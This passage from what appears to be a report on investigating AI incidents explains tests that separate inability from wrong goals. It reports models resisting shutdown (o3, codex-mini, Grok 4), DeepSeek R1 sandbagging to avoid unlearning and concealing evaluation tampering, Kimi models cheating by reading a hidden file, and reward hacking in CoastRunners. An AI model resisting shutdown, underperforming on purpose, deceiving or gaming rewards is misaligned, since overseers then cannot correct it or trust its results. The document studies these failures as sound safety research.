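Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raises the opposite objection, that accidents need no faulty component. They can arise from interactions among parts that each work as their designers intended, and a search for the broken part will then find nothing or, worse, end in blaming someone. Scott and Yampolskiy quote her definitions, under which a failure and an accident can each happen without the other. A failure is the inability of a system or component to perform its expected function, and an accident is an undesired and unplanned event that results in a certain level of loss.

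Robotaxis illustrate Leveson's point well. A car that meets a situation it cannot handle may stop where it is, which lowers the risk of a crash. Koopman and Widen note that the stopped car can also block a fire engine. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of various kinds involving interference by robotaxis. In a separate episode, a concert overloaded the mobile phone network, and cars stopped on a street unconnected with the concert. Looking for the fault inside the driving model would be odd in either situation. Khlaaf draws the general lesson for AI that reliable components do not make a safe system, and recommends hazard analysis of the whole system, including Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

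The working scheme can record such accidents because "nothing wrong in the model" is one of its values. The investigator draws the boundary around the fleet, the network and the fire service, and records a specification fault because nobody specified what a stopped car should do when an emergency vehicle needs the road. Leveson could fairly object that an investigator who can move the boundary this freely can find a "specification fault" behind any accident. That is partly true, but the entry still has some content because it implies a new requirement for the fleet rather than retraining the model to see better.

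Her warning also applies when something really did break. In the larger of the two collections that Wang and colleagues studied, 58 of the failed runs came from a system in which one agent, the orchestrator, directs several others. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter cut off the orchestrator, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The labelers had to name a responsible agent for every run and had no option to name the surrounding software. For 21 of these 26 runs, they named an agent other than the orchestrator.

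## Tests that separate inability from a wrong goal

The record of a failed run rarely shows whether the model could have done better. To find out, an investigator has to decide which results would count as inability and which as a wrong goal, then experiment on the model. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) proposed a definition that makes such experiments possible. The paper is about Codex, an early OpenAI model that completed computer programs.

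"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" defines misalignment by what a model can do, because it is unclear whether such a model has intentions. A model that produces output B when the user would prefer A is misaligned if it can produce A and can also distinguish situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. A latent ability counts if prompting or a little further training can bring it out without adding a new one. An ability also counts if the model succeeds at another task that requires it.

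The trained lift controller with the blind spot fails the second condition because it can't tell a smoky lobby from a clear one. The controller that always heads for the ground floor probably satisfies both conditions, since a little training would let it tell safe landings from unsafe ones and choose a safe one. The definition doesn't require it to know anything about what its owners want.

Codex had learned from public code to continue whatever came before it, so Chen and colleagues predicted that it would follow buggy code with more bugs, even when it could write better code. They took 158 short programming problems and, for 30 of them, wrote solutions with a subtle mistake, such as counting one step too far. Before each new problem, they showed Codex three solved examples, either all correct or all buggy. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was larger for larger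 models. Telling it to write correct code despite the earlier bugs helped only a little.

The growing gap is the most telling result, since one would expect larger models to narrow it if the bugs came from a lack of skill. But the experiment tested only half of the definition. Chen and colleagues assumed, without checking, that they could easily train Codex to detect a request for correct code. They also considered whether the examples were so unusual that the model could not write good code after them, but thought this unlikely because the training data contained plenty of poor code.

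The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because developers train current models to follow instructions and many of these models work as agents. Newer tests apply similar logic to longer tasks. *No More, No Less* (2026) scores agents separately for capability and for "task alignment", which means doing what the user asked and nothing else. While working, an agent comes across text containing a useful cue and a distractor, which is an instruction the user never gave. In one task, three leading agents used the cue, so they could evidently read and apply the text, but only Claude Opus 4.7 ignored the distractor. Across the benchmark, the two scores were only weakly related. GPT-5.5 had the highest capability score but a comparatively low alignment score. Many agents kept to the user's task but also followed the distractor, which is hard to explain as a lack of skill.

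### Intent, competence and mistakes

Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) defines alignment by intent. An AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, even if it fails. An assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its employer wants them is aligned but mistaken. Christiano wanted to separate the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing from the problem of making it good at doing so.

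The Codex conditions provide evidence about a model's intent without requiring anyone to observe it directly. If a model could have produced A and could tell that the user wanted A, neither ignorance nor lack of skill explains why it produced B. But B could still be an ordinary slip. An agent that copies a file correctly in 95 runs out of 100 and overwrites it in the other five meets both conditions, but those five runs are poor evidence that it has a different goal.

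Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developers' intent, from mistakes, in which the system does not know about the harm. For example, a chatbot makes a mistake if it jokes about death to a user without knowing that the user is at a funeral. The paper calls the reason for this harm extrinsic because it depends on a fact outside the system. Intrinsic reasons are present in the model or its training process, and the model "knows" them in a very generous sense. It need not be able to state a reason, as long as a researcher could detect it in the network's internal activity.

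This definition is too broad for an incident investigator. The listed intrinsic reasons include faulty training data, and one of the examples of misalignment is a loan system biased against minorities. By the same standard, a lift controller that cannot detect grey smoke because its training images contained none could count as misaligned. The definition may suit Google DeepMind's purpose of grouping risks by the measures that reduce them, but the Codex definition is better for an investigator who needs to know whether a model *could* have acted otherwise.

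### Elicitation

Elicitation means prompting a model, or training it a little further, to show the best it can do. If an agent broke a customer's program, an investigator might give it the same program with a clearer explanation, more time or a few worked examples. Success would show that the model did not lack the skill altogether, but not that it could have succeeded in the original situation, because the clearer explanation may have supplied a fact it was missing. Codex, for example, could write good code after good examples, but the disputed question was whether it could do so after bad ones. Further training may also teach a skill rather than reveal one, so Chen and colleagues allow only much less data than the original training used.

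Failure is weaker evidence, because the investigator may not have found the right prompt. With weak models, though, inability is often the correct explanation. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) audits 100 failed runs by twelve models on tasks that required working out a project's true requirements. In 24 of the runs, the agent's behavior broke down before alignment became relevant. Small open models broke down this way so often that their near-zero scores reflect a lack of basic capability. In 72 others, the agent mishandled evidence about the requirements. In 21 of these, it ran a check that showed the violation but did not correct it in any of four submissions. Those 72 runs are the ones worth testing further, because the model was competent enough for its goals to affect the result.

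Anyone who uses elicitation also has to decide how often a model must succeed before it "can" do something. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) counts a question as solvable if the model answers it correctly in more than half of repeated attempts. By this rule, 20% of the responses from Qwen3-32B, an open model, were attempts at questions it couldn't solve, and 3.4% were refusals of questions it could. A model that succeeds four times in ten counts as unable under this rule, but it has the ability in the Codex sense. Reporting the success rate is more informative than answering yes or no.

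### Asking about the same evidence

The second Codex condition, that the model can tell what the user wants, needs a different test. The investigator shows the model the evidence the agent had, without the task, and asks a plain question about that evidence. For example, Kiro's developers could have shown the model the same environment and asked whether customers depended on it. A correct answer would show that the model had the knowledge, while a wrong answer would make a capability limit the better explanation.

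Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that?*, used a version of this test on a guessing game. The model had to find a secret number by asking a program whether each guess was too high or too low, and the program gave the right answer only 70% of the time. But the program's code also revealed which file held the number. In 76.8% of runs, Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model, read the file instead of playing. Afterwards it described this as legitimate, but it judged the same conduct illegitimate when asked about it in the third person, so it could apply the standard at least when prompted.

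That qualification matters because a question directs attention to the relevant fact. A model that spots a live database when asked about it may have missed the same line among thousands while working. The question may also elicit the answer the model was trained to give. In another of Aditya and Gerson's experiments, the related model Kimi K2.5 was improving a funding email when it discovered that the company's main client was using the company's product to surveil an ethnic minority in Myanmar. It disclosed this to the investors in 65% of runs. When Aditya and Gerson stopped the run just before the model considered the discovery and asked what it would do, it chose disclosure 78% of the time.

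### Changing one thing and resampling

Resampling means rerunning a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often after editing one detail, to see whether its action changes. If the action depends on that detail, the model should take it more or less often after the edit. Anthropic has used resampling to investigate Claude's attacks on real systems during security tests. Aditya and Gerson found that controlled edits to the prompt or surroundings were by far the most effective way to check a hypothesis about a model's motives.

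Aditya and Gerson tested DeepSeek R1, another open model, on a maths evaluation whose files included a note from an earlier copy of R1. According to the note, the copy had made the questions too easy so that nobody could accurately assess the models for use in autonomous weapons. The evaluation ended by asking whether R1 had noticed anything suspicious, and in 46.9% of runs R1 concealed the tampering. When they attributed the tampering to a whistleblowing employee instead, the rate fell to 7.4%.

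R1 might have thought that the question did not cover the note. To check this, Aditya and Gerson changed the note to say that the earlier copy had tampered with the questions for fun, and R1 then hid the tampering in only one of 86 runs. R1 might also have trusted its own copy more than it trusted an employee, but its reasoning expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%). Aditya and Gerson tentatively conclude that R1 deceived mainly to stay consistent with what it believed was its own earlier decision. This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, because the control shows that R1 could report the tampering and the edit shows what changed its behavior.

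Such edits can mislead when a model has several reasons for the same action. In the email experiment, removing the ethically troubling content reduced disclosure from 65% to 35%, and removing several factors together reduced it to about 3%. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate only from 65% to 59%, but once Aditya and Gerson had removed the other main reasons, the same change lowered it from 19% to 3%. An investigator who edited only the original email would have concluded that the country didn't matter.

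### Repeating the run

A simpler test is to repeat the run without editing anything. If the model does the same wrong thing every time, that suggests a systematic cause, whereas if its answers scatter, the original failure may have been a slip. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this into a measurement using a standard formula from statistics:

Error = Bias² + Variance

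Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how far single answers spread around that average. The share of error due to variance, which they call error-incoherence, is

Error-incoherence = (sum of variance over all questions) / (sum of error over all questions)

It runs from 0, when the model always errs in the same way, to 1, when its errors have no consistent direction.

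Suppose that in a certain fire the right destination for a lift is the fifth floor, and that the error is the square of the distance in floors. Three controllers each make four runs:

| Controller | Floors chosen | Average error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3, 7, 3, 7 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3, 5, 3, 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

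A and B are equally bad on average, but A keeps going to the third floor, while B misses in both directions. C makes smaller errors than A overall but is more incoherent, so high incoherence doesn't mean that a model is worse.

Hägele and colleagues applied the idea to science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, mostly with at least 30 runs per question. For multiple-choice questions they used a version of the formula for probabilities, and for software repairs they compared which automatic tests each attempt passed. The models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or acted. Longer runs were more incoherent than shorter runs even on the same question, though about equally accurate, so the extra time that hard questions take doesn't fully explain the trend.

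In the Qwen3 family, larger models erred more consistently on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a toy problem, networks learned to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward a minimum. Bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased, which suggests the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI on hard tasks to resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

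Their results apply to incidents only in part, because they believe none of their tasks had a meaningfully faulty reward. They divide bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what people intended. More capable models may reduce the first part and the variance, but not the second part. They worry that the second part would come to dominate where the reward is badly specified. Reward hacking is such a case, so their results do not show that it will become rarer or less consistent.

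A more basic objection for a single incident is that a missing skill can also cause the same failure every time. The lift controller that cannot detect grey smoke will stop at the burning lobby in every run, so all of its error is bias. The same is true of the controller that has learned to head for the ground floor. In dependability terminology, a fault is solid if an engineer can reproduce it at will and elusive if not, and both capability limits and learned goals can be of either kind.

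A learned goal can also produce behavior that varies between runs. An agent that tries to pass tests by any means might edit a test in one run, copy the expected answer in another and write honest code in a third. These runs look consistent only if the investigator records the result rather than the method. The point where a rerun begins also affects how consistent the behavior looks. In the guessing game, Kimi K2.5 cheated in only six of 99 runs, which looks like an occasional slip. But when Aditya and Gerson restarted one of those six after its first paragraph of reasoning, the model cheated in 25 of 29 runs.

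Repetition is most useful in combination with the other tests. If an agent has the skill and can tell what the user wants, a slip is a reasonable explanation for doing the wrong thing in one run out of 50, but probably not in 45. The pattern also affects the remedy. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduces variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers but leaves bias unchanged. They point out that averaging is of little use to an agent whose actions cannot be undone.

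### Changing what is rewarded

A model that has learned to seek a high score should behave differently when something else earns the score. A developer can test this by retraining the model with a corrected reward, but as with the lift, a successful repair may not show which fault the model had. The developer can instead change the reward described in the prompt, which takes less work than retraining. If the model's behavior follows the stated reward, that suggests a learned goal and also shows that the model can behave either way. If its behavior doesn't change, the model may lack the skill, have a different goal or not treat the prompt as true.

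Aditya and Gerson tried this on the guessing game by presenting it as a casual pastime instead of a serious assessment. Cheating by Kimi K2 Thinking fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. The true effect of the assessment may be larger than this drop of about 20 percentage points, because the edit also left the odd setup with less explanation. In its reasoning, the model more often treated the game as a hacking puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged it to look for the file.

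A statement about rewards is also an instruction. A prompt that offers points for stopping implies that someone wants the model to stop, so a model that stops may be following the instruction rather than seeking the points. A dispute about whether models resist being switched off was partly about how to distinguish these two explanations.

### The shutdown dispute

In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (July 2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research report that some models interfered with their own shutdown. The researchers gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the models received a message that the computer would shut down, which would leave the task unfinished. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Three OpenAI models sometimes prevented shutdown even when instructed in the prompt to allow it, while Claude 3.7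 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied with that instruction.

Some readers objected that the prompt told models both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that made finishing impossible. When Palisade clarified the wording in response, resistance fell, but codex-mini, a coding model, still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task". Schlatter and colleagues also looked for signs of a survival motive. Resistance rose substantially in every model they tested when the prompt warned that the model would never run again, though they cautioned that this prompt was especially unrealistic.

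Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suspected a simpler cause. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they rebuilt the experiment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition. They counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, a stricter standard than Palisade's, which counted only successful sabotage. Gemini complied immediately in 7% of runs when it had no advance instruction about shutdown, and in 84% when the prompt told it in advance to allow shutdown. In the remaining runs, it reasoned about finishing the task or saving its work.

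Rajamanoharan and Nanda then wrote a prompt that put shutdown above every other instruction and explained how to comply. Compliance rose to 100%, and stayed there when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. The same prompts eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs. In a control, the shutdown request came after the models had submitted their answers, so it did not conflict with the task. All three models always complied. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behavior better than a drive to survive, although they did not rule out a mild preference for survival.

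They also tried Palisade's clearer prompts in their own version of the experiment, where those prompts worked less well than their own. This explains some of the disagreement but also shows how much depended on wording. Their successful prompt changed both the order of priority and the directions for complying, so the result does not show which change the models needed.

Palisade later extended the experiment to thirteen models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs without an instruction to comply. Adding that instruction reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told that shutdown took priority over its current task, but in only 2% when told that it took priority over any other instruction. Thorstad objects that the experiment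 uses a single harmless task and that most of the remaining problem comes from one model. Both objections are fair if the question is whether AI systems in general will resist shutdown, but they matter less to an investigator who wants to know what was wrong with Grok 4.

The two teams disagree less than the exchange suggests, because Palisade also attributes much of the resistance to a drive to complete tasks. A reader of Palisade's report tested a related idea, that the models act as if a hidden grader will score them at the end. The reader rewrote the prompt to state that a model earned points for completing the user's task, or for shutting down if a shutdown was imminent. Resistance fell to zero in 100 runs for o3 and o4-mini, and to one in 100 for codex-mini. It was still at most two in 100 when the prompt also warned that the model would never run again. These results are good evidence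 against a strong survival drive in those models, but weaker evidence for the hidden-grader idea, because the new prompt also removed several sources of confusion.

A critic of Google DeepMind's reply argued that the resistance to shutdown was worrying even without a survival drive. A model that blocks shutdown so it can finish its task is following the reasoning that safety researchers have long feared, that staying switched on is useful for almost any goal. Clear instructions may override that reasoning in one setting without removing it. One of the investigators replied that the results fitted a narrower explanation, in which the shutdown happened to obstruct the model's task. A general tendency toward self-preservation might also exist, but this experiment was no longer evidence for it.

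Classified by origin and nature, the original experiment had a specification fault, because the prompt did not establish which instruction took priority. A second fault could still be recorded for the model. Codex-mini resisted in nearly half of its runs even when an instruction addressed the conflict directly, and the reader's rewritten prompt showed that it could stop. Schlatter and colleagues also report that models sometimes repeated their instructions accurately and then described doing the opposite. The most plausible second fault is therefore a learned tendency to finish tasks, but a capability limit may have contributed, since the reader found codex-mini confused by the original setup.

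### Hidden ability, recognized tests and unreliable reasoning

All of these tests are less reliable if a model sandbags, meaning it deliberately does worse than it can, because a model that hides a skill looks the same from outside as one that lacks it. In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya studied a case that seemed to involve sandbagging for self-preservation. They gave DeepSeek R1 an arithmetic test with a document stating that any model scoring above 50% would undergo "unlearning", meaning training to remove knowledge or skills, and would not be deployed. R1 could score nearly 100%, but it scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs. OpenAI's o3 scored 50% or less in 31.6% of runs.

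R1's reasoning showed that it was often unsure what the user wanted. The prompt said that the developers wanted to see whether they could deploy the model, and the document said that they would deploy only low scorers, so R1 inferred that it should score low. Gerson and Aditya removed the prompt's phrase about deployment and rewrote the document to make the user's wishes clearer, but left the consequences unchanged. The underperformance rates fell to 4.2% for R1 and zero for o3. A weaker edit could have led them to the wrong conclusion, because R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs when they only added a sentence saying that they wanted to measure the model's maximum ability. In many of those runs, R1 acknowledged the sentence before giving reasons to disregard it. They are less sure about o3, because OpenAI does not release its full reasoning.

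R1 scored low here on purpose, though it did so to please the user. An investigator who saw only the scores might have recorded a capability limit. When the incentive was reversed so that low scores brought the penalty, R1 scored 50% or less in only five of 432 runs, which showed that it had the ability. This test works only on a model that responds to the stated stakes, because one that underperformed under both conditions would still look unable.

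Models may also recognize that they are being tested. In Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment, Gemini questioned whether the message was part of the real challenge in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply. It failed less often when given an advance instruction, but it raised this question in 89% of those failures. Aditya and Gerson distinguish a model that merely notices an artificial setting from one that works out what the test measures and adjusts its behavior. In their email experiment, Kimi K2.5 behaved almost identically whether or not it mentioned a possible test, which suggests that it merely noticed the setting. But they could only sort the runs by what the model wrote, so any run in which it recognized the test without saying so would have been put in the wrong group.

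The same problem affects every conclusion drawn from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it acts. When Aditya and Gerson required Kimi K2.5 to justify its changes to the email, it mentioned protecting investors in 100% of its justifications, the law in 97% and ethics in 84%, yet removing the ethical content had reduced disclosure more than any other single edit. Written reasons can still affect behavior. When Aditya and Gerson used resampling to repeatedly replace R1's sentences about who had tampered with the evaluation, its rate of deception fell significantly. The text alone could not have shown that those sentences affected what R1 did, because it would have looked the same if R1 had made up its reasons afterwards.

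## Two game-playing agents that pursued the wrong thing: CoastRunners and CoinRun

Two video-game experiments come close to a controlled comparison between a bad reward and bad training data. In both, an agent trained by reinforcement learning became skilled at a game but used that skill to do something its developers did not want. The boat in CoastRunners had the wrong reward, while the character in CoinRun had the right reward but trained on levels that did not distinguish the intended goal from a simpler one. Both agents are tiny by current standards, which makes them easier to diagnose. The reward is a simple rule, researchers can rerun the agent thousands of times, and there is no prompt that the agent might have misunderstood.

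### The boat that did not finish

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games and trained the agent on the score.

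The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could drive in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movements to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players. According to OpenAI, completing the course normally could not have earned as high a score.

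An example with invented numbers shows why. If the course has 30 targets worth ten points each, a boat that hits them all on the way to the finish earns 300 points. Each lap of the lagoon earns 30 points, so the circling boat is ahead after eleven laps and pulls further ahead with each one after that.

DeepMind (2020) explains the loop as a problem of reward shaping, which means giving an agent some reward on the way to a goal instead of only at the end. Shaping can change which behavior is best unless it is "potential-based". In the simplest version of that idea, each position *s* has a value Φ(*s*), such as the distance covered along the course, and the reward for a move is the change in that value. The rewards for going from *a* to *b* to *c* and back to *a* then cancel:

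[Φ(*b*) − Φ(*a*)] + [Φ(*c*) − Φ(*b*)] + [Φ(*a*) − Φ(*c*)] = 0

A boat that returned to its starting point would have earned nothing. In CoastRunners, the same targets earned points again on every lap.

In dependability terms, the specification fault was the choice of the game's score as the reward. The fault became active during training, when the agent began to hit the same targets repeatedly, and the resulting errors were high scores for circling. The training process failed when it delivered a boat that did not race. The benchmark also measured the score, so anyone who looked only at that number would have thought the agent was better than people at a racing game.

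This is reward hacking, which language models also do when they tamper with programming tests. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites a formal condition for it from Skalse and colleagues (2022). A proxy reward is "hackable" if one policy, or rule for choosing actions, earns a strictly higher proxy reward than another but a strictly lower true reward. The proxy in CoastRunners meets this condition because circling earns more proxy reward than racing but less true reward.

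The AI Incident Database lists the AI as the main cause of the CoastRunners incident and the timing as post-deployment. These labels describe where the trouble appeared, but people introduced the fault earlier, when they chose the reward.

### Did the boat have a learned goal?

The boat did exactly what it was rewarded for, but the reward does not determine what the agent learned. It may have learned to look for points wherever they are, to hit targets that look a certain way, or just to keep turning at a certain rate in that lagoon. All three would look the same on this course. If OpenAI had removed the lagoon's targets, a boat that looked for points should have gone elsewhere, while a boat that had only learned to turn would have kept circling. OpenAI does not mention such a test, so the second entry, for the learned goal, should be "learned goal, content unknown". This entry adds little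 to the explanation of this one race, but anyone who wanted to use the boat on another course would need to know what goal it had learned.

The boat was not misaligned in the sense used here, because nothing in its training indicated that people wanted it to finish. OpenAI's proposed remedies therefore concern the reward: letting the agent imitate human players, having people rate some of its runs, or inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games. OpenAI noted a risk in the last approach, which is that an agent trained on racing games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly treat leaving the road as minor where the stakes are higher. That fault would lie in what the training covered, as it did in CoinRun.

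### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin is the only source of reward, and in the standard game it is always at the far right. Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps, then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random but reachable place. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The experiment appears in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), whose 2022 version has the better-known title *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

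It sometimes hit the coin by accident, which makes the failure harder to measure than it sounds. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, which looks like a modest success. But a baseline that moved and jumped to the right at random, without looking at the screen, collected the coin in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one of their levels, it jumps against the right-hand wall forever while the coin lies in plain view behind it. (Koch and colleagues used a different baseline, so the two papers' scores are not comparable.)

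Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) ran a neater check in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They trained their own CoinRun agent and then made the coin invisible. The agent's average reward over 1,000 runs hardly changed, so seeing the coin had almost no effect on whether the agent collected it.

The dormant fault in the model is a tendency to go right regardless of where the coin is. It was harmless throughout training because going right always led to the coin. Its activation pattern is a coin that lies off the agent's usual path. Moving the coin doesn't always activate the fault, since the agent still picks up a moved coin that is in its way. A tester who tried only a few levels could easily have missed the fault.

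Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of cases. As that share rose, the agent ran past the coin to the end of the level less often. One reader of their chart estimated that 2% cut these failures by about two-thirds, but also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share rose. Shah and colleagues found that the coin's position could vary within quite a narrow range. An agent that had only seen coins in the rightmost fifth of a level went on to collect coins anywhere.

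When researchers changed only the training levels and kept the reward the same, the agent learned to go for the coin. This is about the strongest evidence one could get that the fault arose in training. The repair was also easy, at least for someone who already knew that the coin's position was the problem. Shah and colleagues point out that every training process leaves many features of the world fixed, such as the absence of a pandemic or a major war, and developers cannot vary them all.

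### The coin, the wall or the right

It is still not obvious what the CoinRun agent was pursuing. In the 2022 version of their paper, Koch and colleagues separately examined the agent's "actor", which chooses the moves, and its "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come and so helps to train the actor. On 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and a coin's presence made no discernible difference. The critic had apparently learned to associate the end wall with reward.

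Koch and colleagues then let the agent pass through that wall. If the actor had been heading for the wall, it should have stopped there or turned back. In all 114 runs where it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, although the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall. The developers wanted the agent to reach the coin, the critic gave high estimates near the wall, and the actor moved right. These differences didn't affect the agent's behavior until someone changed the levels.

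The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates goal misgeneralization with a coin experiment of this kind and says the agent navigated to the coin's original location. In CoinRun, the agent's behavior at the permeable wall is evidence against that description. A short description of a learned goal is a hypothesis, and refuting this one required a specially built level.

### The formal definition

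Armstrong and colleagues give the most compact definition of goal misgeneralization. Let *R* be the intended reward and π the agent's policy, and let π*ᴿ* be a policy that earns as much of *R* as possible. The agent misgeneralizes if there is some other reward *R′* such that

in training: π ≈ π*ᴿ′* ≈ π*ᴿ*

in the new situations: π ≈ π*ᴿ′*, but π is not close to π*ᴿ*

In their account of CoinRun, *R* is 1 for getting the coin and *R′* is 1 for reaching the right-hand end.

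The trouble with this definition is that somebody can invent an *R′* for any behavior at all, including that of an agent that spins on the spot. Koch and colleagues therefore add a test of whether the agent is pursuing anything. They compare two explanations of a recorded path τ. In one, an agent is heading for some goal from a fixed list. In the other, a "device" reacts by a fixed rule to whatever is directly in front of it. If both explanations start out equally likely, then

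*P*(agent | τ) = *p*ₐ(τ) / (*p*ₐ(τ) + *p*_d(τ))

where *p*ₐ(τ) and *p*_d(τ) are the probabilities of the path under the agent and device explanations. Koch and colleagues tried this on artificial paths through a grid of squares. In the middle columns, a smaller number means a better explanation.

| Path | −log *p*ₐ | −log *p*_d | *P*(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training position, path leads to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
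| Goal moved, path leads to the old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, path wanders at random | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test identifies the wandering path as a capability failure, but it treats the second and fourth paths alike because both lead somewhere. They differ only in reward, which is low for the second and high for the fourth. So a policy misgeneralizes if its paths look purposeful but it earns little of the intended reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* notes that Koch and colleagues never formally define how little counts. They also concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so it is no use for a coding agent.

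Shah and colleagues also require that the model be capable of the intended task in the new situation, a condition that matters more to an investigator. As in the Codex paper, an ability counts if a little tuning can bring it out. Without this condition, an agent that moves right because it cannot recognize a coin away from the end wall could count as having the wrong goal.

CoinRun probably meets the condition. Armstrong and colleagues built a system called ACE, which used 50 of the new levels, without any reward, to generate two candidates for the true reward, roughly "get the coin" and "go right". After a single choice between the two, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps, 0.05% of the original training. It then collected the coin in 71.70% of levels and turned back for coins that the standard agent left behind. ACE is a company's proprietary product, and 71.70% is far from perfect,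 but such short training is unlikely to have retaught the agent the whole game.

Shah and colleagues also show both kinds of failure in a single agent. The agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order in a simulated world. During training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully through the obstacles and repeatedly collected penalties. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its past rewards.

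### A language model that asked "What's 6?"

Shah and colleagues found a similar fault in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten worked examples in which a user asks for the value of an expression such as *x* + *y* − 3 and the computer asks for the unknown values before answering. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. But when a user asked for 6 + 2, which has none, it replied "What's 6?" After the user answered that 6 was 6, it gave the correct answer, 8.

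The prompt correctly asked for the answer once all the variables were known. The fault was in the examples, which fitted the rule "ask at least one question, then answer" equally well. An expression with no unknowns activates the fault. Gopher could evidently add 6 and 2, so a capability limit is a poor explanation.

This is closest to a training fault with a learned goal in the working scheme, but it fits only loosely because nobody changed Gopher's parameters, and the tendency presumably lasted only while the ten examples were in the prompt. Anyone who writes a prompt with examples is doing a small amount of training, and can introduce this kind of fault without access to the model's parameters.

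### Which goal did the developers specify?

The CoinRun agent arguably did nothing wrong, since its training levels fitted "go right" just as well as "get the coin", and nothing the developers gave it expressed which one they meant. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to pick out the coin. *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* goes further, arguing that if training has successfully optimized what it was set to optimize, a failure to carry over to new situations is always an "outer alignment" failure, meaning a failure to specify what people want. Both games would then have specification faults, and the contrast between them would disappear.

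Shah and colleagues work through an example that shows how loosely a few examples can determine a goal. An assistant learns to book flights for Alice from two of her past choices. It scores each flight as

score = *c* × price + *s* × stops + *n* × night

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise. Alice once chose a non-stop night flight at a price of 7 over a night flight at 4 and a day flight at 8, each with one stop. Her other choice was similar. Together, the two choices require only that 3*c* ≥ *s*, *n* ≥ *c* + *s* and *c* + *n* ≥ *s*. Alice's real weights are *c* = −1, *s* = −5 and *n* = −3, since she dislikes high prices, stops and night flights. But the weights 1, −5 and 2 satisfy the same conditions, because her dislike of stops is enough to explain both choices. Now offer the assistant two non-stop flights, one by day at 5 and one by night at 9. Alice's weights give −5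 and −12, so she would take the first. The other weights give 5 and 11, so the assistant books the expensive night flight.

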